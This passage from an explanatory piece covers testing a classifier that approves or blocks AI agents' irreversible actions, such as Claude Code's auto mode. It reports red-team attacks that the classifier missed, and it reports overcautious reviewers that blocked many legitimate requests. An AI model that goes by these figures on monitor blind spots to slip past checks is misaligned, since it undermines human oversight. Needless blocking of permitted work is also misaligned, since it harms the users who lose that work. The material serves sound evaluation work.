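|---|---|---|
| A new tool | The types of irreversible action available to the agent | Add a "never tested" row, then test that type |
| Different backups or deletion delays | The reference labels | Repeat the undo trials for the affected actions |
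| Different permissions | What the agent can do, and who can undo it | Review the list of types and the affected labels |
| A new model for the agent | The mix of actions and the base rate | Label a new random sample of its actions |
| A new model, prompt, rule or threshold for the estimator | Its predictions | Repeat every test |

A change in backups can make a correct prediction wrong even if the estimator stays the same. When Railway added its 48-hour delay to API deletions, "irreversible" became the wrong prediction for deletions that customers could now cancel.

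The estimator can also change even if the team using it does nothing. In March, auto mode's classifier ran on the model Sonnet 4.6 and blocked pushes straight to a project's main branch. According to Anthropic's *Permission modes*, it now runs on Sonnet 5 by default, users can choose a different model, and it generally allows pushes to the main branch. Each organisation can also list the servers and services it trusts, which changes what the classifier blocks. The 17% from March was therefore measured on an earlier system. Wu and colleagues tested another system, with an OpenAI model as the classifier and a different model for the agent.

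Retests should compare individual cases as well as totals. Apollo Research, an AI safety company, attacked auto mode with synthetic cases. Anthropic then strengthened the classifier, and Apollo tested it again on cases that Anthropic had never seen. The new version caught about half of the attacks that the old one had missed, but missed about 2% of those that the old one had caught. These new misses can't be seen in the overall miss rate, which fell from 12% to 7%. Jing and colleagues found a far worse trade-off when they added a second reviewer to a model that had wrongly approved one of 1,215 requests. The reviewer stopped that request but also rejected 171 legitimate ones.

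The validator should also count separately the actions that the system blocked because the estimator gave no usable answer. With one answer format, a small model that Jing and colleagues tested let through none of the 80 forbidden operations, but 58 of those blocks happened because the program could not read the model's answer. The system also completed only 10 of the 80 permitted operations. When the model was forced to answer in a readable form, the system completed 71 permitted operations and still no forbidden ones. Claude Code also denies an action when no verdict arrives, so an unreliable connection could make its recall look higher than it would be from the classifier's judgement alone.
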